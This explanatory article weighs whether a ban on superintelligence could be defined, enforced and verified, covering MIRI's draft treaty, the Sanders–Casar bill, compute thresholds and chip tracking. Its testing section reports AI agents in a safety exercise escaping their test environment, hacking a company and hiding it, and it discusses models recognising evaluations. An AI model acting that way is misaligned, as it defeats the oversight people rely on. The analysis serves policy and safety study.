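# Feasibility objections to banning superintelligence, and the replies of the ban's advocates

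## What do the proposed bans prohibit, and what would make one infeasible?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that roughly matches people across those tasks. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and some legislators have proposed outlawing the development of superintelligence, either in one country or worldwide by treaty. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California; ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London; and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They mainly worry that nobody knows how to give such a capable system the goals its makers intend, and that people could not correct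 it or switch it off if its goals were wrong. Many critics accept some or all of this but argue that a ban would not work.

The proposed bans use "superintelligence" in its older sense, which is much narrower than the one President Trump introduced in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead. His usage includes ordinary chatbots.

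### Training, FLOP and chips

Developers train a modern AI model rather than programming its behavior line by line. In training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers, to improve its outputs by some measure. Developers usually do most of the training in one long stage on a huge body of data (pre-training), then adapt the model to particular tasks (post-training). Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and does not change the parameters. A government can therefore forbid new training and still let people use existing models.

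A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. A bigger run generally produces a more capable model. Better methods and data do too, so the same number of FLOP produces more capable models over time.

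Developers train on AI chips, processors specialized for doing many of these operations in parallel. Since the chips differ in speed, people who draft rules for them count them in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision the drafters use as their standard. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and ten thousand would take a little over a day. Real chips run well below their peak, so both times would be longer in practice, but the ratio between them holds. Training at the frontier takes thousands of these expensive chips, which is why people hope it can be policed.

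### Four proposals

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the least detailed of the proposals and has the most signatures. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and firm public support for going ahead. The Statement is a demand rather than a draft law, so it does not create inspectors or penalties, or specify who would decide that the conditions had been met.

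A month later, MIRI's technical governance team tried to supply the missing mechanisms in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement, and other states with significant leverage over AI could join the council later. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They want every country to join the agreement itself, and they expect sanctions and access to AI infrastructure to persuade reluctant ones.

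At its core, the draft sets two limits on training. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP require the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need no approval. The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute, so under the agreement nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could keep using R1. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

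Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are. The coalition would trace existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and it would track new ones from the factory. It would forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to those facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. Somebody who kept just under the cluster limit could still break the training limit, but only slowly, because 16 H100s at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

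Researchers can also make AI more capable by inventing better methods, so the draft restricts research as well as chips. Governments would outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification, and would check compliance through measures such as interviews with researchers. For states and companies that refuse to comply, the draft lists export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, "if needed", disruption of the forbidden project. Under the draft, the halt could last for decades.

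Some of these details are still unsettled. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a companion text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. It has the same 10²⁴ limit and 16-chip rule, but it replaces the American and Chinese council with one of 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. It also adds a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which would cover developers who heavily improve an existing model, and gives states 120 days to move their large clusters into declared facilities. The drafters say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are best guesses.

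The American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on September 3, 2026 and unveiled the legislation on September 23, when it still had no bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill has three layers of prohibition.

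The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which its sponsors define by what a system can do. Even if evidence showed that superintelligence was safe, Congress would have to pass another law to end the ban. The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence but show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced AI systems without human input.

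The remaining layer is a temporary pause for developers of advanced AI, which would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, firms would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing one. Casar has said that the pause would not cover all AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would apply to models that meet certain technical requirements, but the sponsors' one-page summary gives no FLOP threshold for an "advanced" model.

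Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is more specific about punishment. A person who violated or evaded the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the end of its legal existence. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls, but the domestic ban could take effect before any agreement was reached.

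A bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME report from September 8, links the British and American bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. A British law could not by itself stop a laboratory in California or Beijing. The American bill has the same problem with laboratories abroad, but fewer of the leading developers are in Britain than in the United States.

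These prohibitions differ enough that an objection that is strong against one may be weak against another. MIRI's draft forbids much of the development that would lead to superintelligence and sets its limits in FLOP, so in principle an inspector could establish a violation without knowing what the model can do. The American bill forbids superintelligence itself and some of the capabilities that would precede it, so somebody has to test for them. The Statement and MIRI's draft describe a ban that could one day end, while the American ban on superintelligence is permanent.

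### Four ways for a ban to be infeasible

Critics who call such a ban infeasible may mean that nobody could verify it. A rule is hard to check if its wording does not specify what it forbids, or if people can break it where no inspector will look. MIRI's drafters treat verification as the central design problem because they assume that the United States and China do not trust each other and that each will want to check for itself that the other has no secret project.

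A different claim is that governments or companies would not obey a ban, even if violations could be detected. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, then left it and built them. Its success can't be explained by a lack of information among other governments. A critic who makes this claim can accept that inspectors would find every data center on Earth and still doubt that anyone would do much about what they found.

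Or the critic may think that the ban would work at first but later stop working. If researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will eventually permit what its drafters meant to prevent. This is a bigger problem for a permanent ban than for the Statement's, which has to hold only until its two conditions are met.

Finally, a ban could be infeasible because no legislature would pass it and no pair of great powers would sign it. Scher and colleagues, who advocate a ban, concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it in place today, but that advances in AI could weaken it later. The American bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times as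 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Different evidence bears on each of these. Whether a ban could win enough votes, for example, is a separate question from whether satellites could find a hidden data center. But the issues also affect each other. When trust is low, obedience depends partly on verification, because a government that expects its rival to cheat undetected has a reason to cheat first. Delay in enacting a ban also makes the technical job harder. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer the world waits, the more likely it is that AI chips will have spread and that the narrow supply chain behind them will have broadened.

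The claim that a ban cannot be enacted is not fully separate from the other objections, because people's support for a ban depends in part on whether they think it could work. If legislators reject a ban only because they believe nobody could verify it, their reluctance adds nothing to the verification objection. Political will can also change faster than the physics of chips. Less than a year after MIRI's drafters wrote that there was no political will for a ban, legislators in two countries had introduced bills. This is weak evidence of movement, since many bills never become law.

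Two other common complaints are that a ban would entrench today's leading AI companies and that campaigning for one draws effort away from smaller reforms. Neither is a claim of infeasibility, because someone could oppose a ban on either ground while believing it would be passed, obeyed and enforced.

### Compared with what?

Whether a ban is feasible depends on how well it has to work. It could be required to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence, or only to make the world less risky than it would be without the ban. A ban can meet the second standard while failing the first. The NPT failed the first because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. It probably met the second, since observers generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been.

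The advocates' own claims give some support to the stricter standard. *If Anyone Builds It* says that a single superintelligence, built by any state outside the treaty, would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. The NPT's record should therefore reassure the advocates less than it reassures supporters of ordinary arms control, since the world has survived four additional nuclear powers but, on the advocates' view, would not survive one superintelligence.

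But it does not follow that only a perfect ban is worth having. Suppose that without a ban the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence over some period is *p*. With a ban, let *v* be the chance that somebody breaks the rules and succeeds in building it, and *h* the chance that what they build then causes a catastrophe. Let *r* be the extra catastrophic risk that the ban itself creates, for instance a war over enforcement or an abuse of the new surveillance powers. Then, roughly, the ban lowers the total risk if

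*v* × *h* + *r* < *p*.

A ban that some people break can still be much better than no ban, but it can also be worse. Suppose *p* is 10 percent, a figure that Scher and colleagues use to argue that even a modest risk of extinction would be unacceptable. The other numbers here are invented. If *v* is 30 percent and *h* is 20 percent, the risk from violators is 6 percent, and the ban is an improvement as long as it adds less than 4 percentage points of new risk. If *v* is 60 percent instead, the risk from violators is 12 percent, and the world would be safer without the ban. This can happen because people who break a ban may well be more reckless or hurried than people who obey it.

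Suppose next that someone holds the bleakest view, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would certainly kill everyone. Then *h* is 1, and apart from *r*, all that matters is whether the ban lowers the chance that anyone builds it. So although people with this view fear a single violation the most, they have the least reason to demand a perfect ban before acting.

They do have reason to ask what a delay would achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how far beyond that point superintelligence lies.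 Whether a two-year delay is worthwhile depends on what researchers could learn about controlling such systems in the meantime.

A ban can also be compared with other policies, not only with doing nothing. Scher and colleagues list strict licensing of AI developers, a single international project, and a race in which one country slows its rivals down. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but declined to endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. By this standard, a critic who says a ban is the wrong policy has to show that some such alternative would leave less risk. Like a ban, most of those alternatives would also require governments to enact them, obey them and verify compliance.

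## Can superintelligence be defined well enough to ban it?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, and nobody has a test that would identify one. Even AGI is still theoretical, as Roll Call points out. Some critics conclude that legislators cannot ban superintelligence. A prosecutor can prove that a gun is an illegal machine gun by showing a jury that it fires automatically, but would have no comparable way to prove that a particular model is superintelligent.

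But legislators have banned things that did not exist. In 2001 the British Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", although nobody had cloned a person. A doctor would know whether he was doing that, and a court could establish it without waiting for a cloned child to be born. Parliament could single out this step because scientists had already cloned a sheep and understood the procedure. Nobody knows which step in AI development would be decisive, so the drafters of a superintelligence ban have to describe either the finished system or something they hope will always come before it. The difficulty of measuring superintelligence is therefore a much stronger objection to a ban than the fact that it does not exist, which is a weak one.

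### What the definitions cover

The Statement on Superintelligence does not define superintelligence in its one-sentence demand, but its preamble describes what the signatories have in mind. MIRI's drafters wrote a formal definition. Sanders and Casar have published two differently worded definitions, one in their September 3 summary and one in a later announcement quoted by Common Dreams.

| Text | How good compared with people | At what | Alternative test |
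|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | "significantly outperform all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | None |
| MIRI's draft, November 2025 | Superhuman enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction | No tasks specified | None |
| American proposal, September 3, 2026 | "match or exceed" human performance | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Able to disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
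| American proposal, September 23, 2026 | "exceeds" human performance | "most domains" | Able to "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most. A system that only matches people is AGI, so the earlier wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. The sponsors published that wording the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and people were soon arguing over whether Astra was AGI. A court might have had to settle that argument to apply the ban. The sponsors may not have intended to ban AGI. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that, on the day the wording was published, Sanders's office described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence".

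Neither American version specifies which humans count. The Statement's "all humans" sets the threshold at the best person in each task, whereas "human performance" could mean an expert's or an ordinary adult's. Current chatbots can translate Finnish and solve calculus problems better than most adults, so if the comparison is with ordinary adults, many existing products are already close to the threshold. "Most domains" is also unclear, because somebody has to decide whether chemistry is one domain or fifty.

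The September 3 wording also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities, but the September 23 announcement omits this phrase. Without such a provision, a developer could stay legal by leaving out a last, cheap stage of post-training and letting its customers add it. Congress used a comparable phrase in 1994, when it banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds or that a person could readily convert to hold more.

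The alternative test in the American proposal does not require counting domains. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is very close to MIRI's definition. This test directly addresses the reason for the ban, but it is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can run an experiment to see whether a system could do this.

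### A line that developers find by crossing it

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who wants a ban to succeed, makes the legal case against such definitions in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025). She had repeatedly seen proposals to prohibit any AI that might lead to human extinction. She argues that a useful law has to apply before the harm, whereas this rule could not take effect until the damage was done and nobody was left to enforce it.

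Taken literally, her argument does not defeat the American bill or MIRI's draft. Both refer to what a system is able to do, and a law can forbid an ability before anyone uses it, just as it can forbid an unexploded bomb. But while an engineer can tell from a bomb's design that it would explode, nobody can tell from an AI model's parameters what it is able to do, so the evidence has to come from its behavior after training. A developer could therefore break the law unknowingly and find out only when the dangerous system was already running. That would be too late if such a system could escape human control within hours or days.

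Uncertainty about which models the ban covers also makes prosecution difficult. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the owner of an unregistered machine gun knew his rifle could fire automatically. If judges read the American bill the same way, a developer who had sincerely misjudged a model could escape conviction. Hernandez proposes strict liability, under which intent and knowledge would not matter. Congress could write that into the law, but it would then be imprisoning people who had no reliable way to know that they were breaking it.

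Vague definitions do not always make a law unworkable. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) asks whether the difficulty of defining AGI really rules out a ban, given that courts convict people of murder based partly on what they intended and believed. Governments could similarly outlaw the attempt to build AGI, whether or not it succeeded. The same writer notes a loophole, which is that a company could claim to be making a scientific tool that is good at thinking and bad at acting. MIRI's drafters close this loophole by presuming that any unauthorized training above the compute limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for.

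Hernandez replies that society can withstand a court's mistake about a murder but not one about superintelligence. She compares AI companies to multinationals that legally avoid most of their tax, and says that a ban companies had "80% avoided" would have failed. Her argument is convincing if violations are as dangerous as the advocates believe, although a partial ban can still reduce the total risk. She also expects a ban to take the form of product-safety law, with fines that companies treat as a business expense. That looks less likely than it did in 2025, because the American proposal applies to development as well as sale and its penalties go well beyond fines.

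She proposes banning precursors. She points to arms control, where officials work with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers. She suggests that equivalents for AI might include the ability to copy itself without help, to acquire resources on a large scale, or to deceive people systematically. The American bill takes the same approach, and its list of precursor characteristics also includes deception.

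The comparison makes these lists look more precise than they are. The plutonium and uranium figures are planning quantities for international inspectors, not treaty limits, but they have a basis in physics because a bomb needs roughly that much material. No known quantity of deception separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Chatbots can already write a convincing lie on request, so a ban on the ability to deceive would cover them, while a ban on "systematic" deception would leave regulators to decide what was systematic. Banning precursors would let regulators act before superintelligence exists, but they would still have to find the precursors by testing.

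### Why testing cannot reveal a model's limits

If a model passes a test honestly, the testers know that it has the ability, but if it fails, they may only have failed to draw the ability out. Researchers call this work elicitation, and small changes in how it is done can make an enormous difference. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that an OpenAI model solved about 18 percent of a set of arithmetic word problems, but about 79 percent when the researchers added the words "Let's think step by step", with no change to the model's parameters. A regulator who had tested the model without those words would have badly underestimated its ability.

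Even with better models, test scores can still depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the task to a model, keeps a record of earlier moves and passes on the model's answers. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of interactive puzzles, all solvable by people, whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier moves. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies, which is sensible for a competition. A regulator enforcing a ban would care more about the higher score, and would have to worry that someone else might soon write an even better harness.

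Models can also recognize tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from evaluations and from ordinary use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. The study did not show that models were hiding abilities, but a model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it, and its developer might even train it to. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recalls a more alarming case, in which OpenAI agents in a safety exercise broke out of their test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to complete their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. Regulators could not simply trust the results of such an exercise.

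Most tests have answers that people already know, so a perfect score cannot distinguish a system that equals human experts from one that far surpasses them. Definitions of superintelligence that use "exceeds" or "significantly outperform" require that distinction. Testers can set problems that no human has solved, and a correct solution would be good evidence of superhuman ability in that field, but a failure would still leave them uncertain.

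### Counting computation instead

MIRI's drafters and some other advocates reply that a ban can forbid training runs above a certain size without having to identify superintelligence. They would set the limit far below the point where anyone expects danger. A developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration. An inspector with access to the data center can check the arithmetic. Like the cloning act, the law would then prohibit an identifiable step toward the outcome that legislators fear.

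Hernandez dislikes compute caps, which she calls "blunt proxies." She expects policymakers to adopt them only if nobody offers anything better, and company lawyers to then find ways around them. Yet computation, counted in FLOP, fits her nuclear analogy better than her own examples do, because it is an input that inspectors can measure, like plutonium and unlike deception.

She is right that a proxy can diverge from the thing it stands for. The Institute for Law & AI calls this the "governance misspecification problem" and gives compute thresholds as one example. A low limit catches models that nobody would call superintelligent. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale, an American company, trained ESM3, a model for designing proteins, with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3 can't hold a conversation or outperform people at most tasks, but on a simple count of FLOP, MIRI's limit would have prohibited it.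 (Protein design has its own risks, but they are a matter for biosecurity rules.) The advocates accept losing such models in exchange for a safety margin. People who expect new medicines from large specialized models will consider the loss greater. Drafters could reduce it with exemptions, though each exemption requires a judgment about what a model can do.

A limit on training compute can also miss capable models that developers trained with less of it. OpenAI released GPT-5 about half a year after GPT-4.5, and it was the more capable model, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, concluded in 2025 that it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI seems to have gained more from intensive post-training of a smaller model than from another increase in pre-training. A limit set just below the compute used for GPT-4.5 could therefore have blocked that model but allowed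 GPT-5.

Compute thresholds can still be useful. Both models almost certainly used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so MIRI's limit would have covered them. Although the size of a training run doesn't reliably show which of two similar models is better, it is a fairly good guide to whether a model is anywhere near the frontier. A threshold therefore works best when it is so low that the ranking of the top models doesn't matter. How long a fixed threshold stays low enough depends on how fast algorithms improve.

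Drafters must also decide which computation to count. A developer can get more ability than its own training total suggests by starting from somebody else's published model, training on text that a larger model wrote, or running a finished model for much longer on each problem. The separate limit for post-training in MIRI's companion draft deals with part of this problem. A rule that counts only training doesn't cover the extra computation that a user runs during inference.

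### One model under both rules

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model, Q, with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is eight times the limit in MIRI's draft, so it is clear before training begins that the run is prohibited, regardless of how capable Q would be.

Under a capability definition the company may start, because nobody yet knows what Q will be able to do. Suppose regulators later compare Q with experienced professionals in 100 fields, and Q does better in 45 of them with the regulators' harness and in 58 with the company's. Whether Q "exceeds" human performance in "most domains" then depends on which harness is used, and the company has an incentive to argue for the regulators'. If the regulators had compared Q with ordinary adults, it might have done better in 90 fields with either harness. Suppose instead that the regulators have only their own harness and approve Q, and that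 a customer writes the better harness six months later. Q then meets the definition without any change to its parameters, perhaps after thousands of people have started using it. The wording does not settle whether the company, the customer or nobody has committed a crime.

Suppose a rival finds a better training method and builds a model with the same abilities as Q using 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The capability definition treats the two models alike, as it should, whereas MIRI's limit prohibits only Q. The smaller run would still need the coalition's approval and monitoring, so officials would know about it, but they would have to judge its danger by something other than its size.

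The capability rule targets the danger itself, but regulators and the company may be unable to agree on whether a system breaks it. The compute rule is clear to apply, though it may ban safe systems or allow dangerous ones. It is still better for a criminal law that has to work before the harm occurs, as long as the threshold is low and officials can revise it.

### Combining the two

Most proposals use both. Stan reports that the American bill's pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold given in the section-by-section summary but not in the one-page version. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department.

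An earlier Senate bill, S.2938 of 2025, used a similar trigger for a much milder purpose. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, it defined an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress. It also defined superintelligence by its capabilities, including long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a comparable Energy Department program that developers of advanced systems would have to take part in. It would collect evidence on how likely such systems were to escape control or help an adversary build weapons.

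The European Union already has a combined rule in force, which shows that legislators can write one, though it imposes safety duties rather than a ban. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. The thresholds in these texts differ by up to a factor of 100, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

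How well a combined rule works depends on whether its capability review can add models to the prohibited group or exempt them from it. A review that can add models is a clear improvement on a threshold alone. If testers find that a small model can design a biological weapon, that is good evidence of danger, and the law can act on it. A review that can exempt a large model is much riskier, because it relies on the model's failure to do dangerous things in a test. The testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities, or the model may have detected that it was being tested.

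The American bill would use reviews in both ways. Its list of precursors would let the department stop a model that had shown a forbidden ability, without having to settle what superintelligence is. But its charters would depend on a finding that an advanced system was safe to build and release. During the pause, the department's staff would have to develop tests good enough to support that finding, or require other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works internally. MIRI's draft avoids the problem above 10²⁴ FLOP by allowing no such release while the halt lasts. Below that threshold, its officials would still have to judge whether a system was safe each time a developer asked them to approve a run.

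## Could inspectors find forbidden training and hidden data centers?

An inspector can check the size of a training run only if she knows where the chips are and what they have been used for. Critics who say nobody could verify a ban start from this point. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and radar can track missile tests, but training a model takes electricity and a building full of computer equipment, and produces a file that can be copied onto a hard drive. Drafters worry most about a government that has billions of dollars to spend on hiding the project and the power to silence people who might reveal it. If such a government can conceal a data center, or misuse one that inspectors already visit, a ban would stop only the countries that kept their word.

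*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' task into three jobs: ensuring that monitored chips aren't used to break the rules, that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and that nobody has a large stock of chips elsewhere. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most AI developers use.) Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could already do the first two jobs. They are much less confident about finding hidden chips, which become harder to find as the forbidden facility gets smaller. They also compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, including MIRI's draft, and found that the proposals concentrate on monitored chips.

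Many people who study verification want a ban or something close to it. MIRI's researchers wrote two of the works discussed below, and Koopmanschap and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns for an AI safety treaty. Researchers who want a ban have a reason to present verification as achievable, so their admissions that a method would fail deserve more weight than their claims that one would work.

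### Checking what known chips are doing

MIRI's draft would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a similar arrangement between rival powers, in which each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

Counting the chips is the simplest part. Inspectors can compare the chips' identifying numbers with a register, then use cameras and exit controls to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart's MIRI review of the available methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), says governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in.

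Inspectors can also be sure that a chip without power is not training anything. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, which is a large part of why they think governments could control declared sites. But the proposed bans would let people keep using existing models, so a great many chips would still be running inference, and inspectors would have the harder task of distinguishing it from training.

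Training one model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data as they adjust the parameters together, while chips answering users' questions can work in small groups that hardly communicate with one another. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The pods could still produce text for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Engineers could build this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could check the wiring without seeing anybody's code. Scher and Thiergart think it may be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. They warn that the restriction might also block permitted work that moves more data, such as generating video, and that developers might learn to train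 with less communication.

However, a pod of 128 chips is too big for MIRI's own limit of 10²⁴ operations. If the chips were H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, a realistic rate for training, a single pod could reach that limit on its own in about seven and a half months. Inspectors would need smaller pods or some way to check what happened inside them.

Inspectors could measure the chips' power use, since training and inference tend to produce different patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this alone would catch a government willing to lose some efficiency to disguise its training. They suggest an inspector could review the code once, record the power pattern while the approved program runs, and afterwards check only that the pattern stays close to the recording.

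Inspectors could also repeat some of the chips' calculations. The operator would keep records of what the chips had done, detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the work. Inspectors would choose parts of those records, rerun the calculations on computers that both governments trusted, and check whether the results matched. They would then compare the verified work with the total that the chips could have performed. If the two were nearly equal, the chips would have had too little capacity left for a secret training run.

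Under a limit as low as MIRI's, "almost nothing" has to mean very little. A data center with 100,000 H100s, again at 40 percent of peak speed, performs about 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would use less than 0.1 percent of that, or a year's work by about 80 of the chips. Even if the records and the meters agreed to within 1 percent, a dozen such runs could go undetected.

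Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organization RAND, avoid this problem by leaving out small runs. They find that governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features on the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they note that smaller ones could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Five thousand H100s working for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times MIRI's limit. The paper is therefore good support for the claim that inspectors could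 one day verify a ban on large training runs, but weaker support for the claim that they could verify a ban as strict as MIRI's.

The most precise evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could record the chip's activity. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets an agreed program examine private data and report whether it complies with the rules, without showing the data to the inspector. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this feature. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions, and a government that owns a chip can take it apart in a laboratory. Engineers could instead put a small, secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anybody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version of this would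 take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

At first, governments would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, chip counts, restrictions on wiring, and programs that protect whistleblowers. The data-interception devices, sensors, jointly trusted computers and secure chips all need more work. Until they are much further along, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers of verification. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they argue that access can often substitute for technology. An inspector who can stand beside the machines and read the code has less need for advanced sensors, and if she still can't tell what a group of chips is doing, she can have them switched off. Two governments that badly wanted a halt could therefore verify it at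 declared sites fairly soon, but they would have to admit foreigners to some of their most sensitive buildings and turn off a lot of useful equipment.

### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the chips that frontier AI requires. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging process that joins them to their memory. That memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories worldwide that make cutting-edge AI chips.

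Inspectors at those factories could register every chip as it was made, then follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored data center. Governments would presume that any transfer outside the system was illegal. MIRI's draft would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that factories for frontier chips are too large and complicated for anyone to build secretly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether by closing a handful of plants.

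This is the advocates' strongest ground. It does not depend on recognizing a suspicious building from space, and it works about as well for small quantities of chips as for large ones, because inspectors follow each chip individually. A thief would find it easier to divert a hundred chips than ten thousand, but even the hundred would leave a gap in the register. (Smugglers have already defeated American export controls, which do not follow every chip in this way.)

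However, the supply chain's concentration gives some countries more power than others. The United States and its allies control most of the steps, so they could deny chips to almost any third country. China makes AI chips in its own factories with older equipment, and inspectors could track those chips only if Beijing let them into the factories. China also claims Taiwan, and would object to many of the ways Taiwan's government might take part in a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and concede that these may make verification fail before technical problems do.

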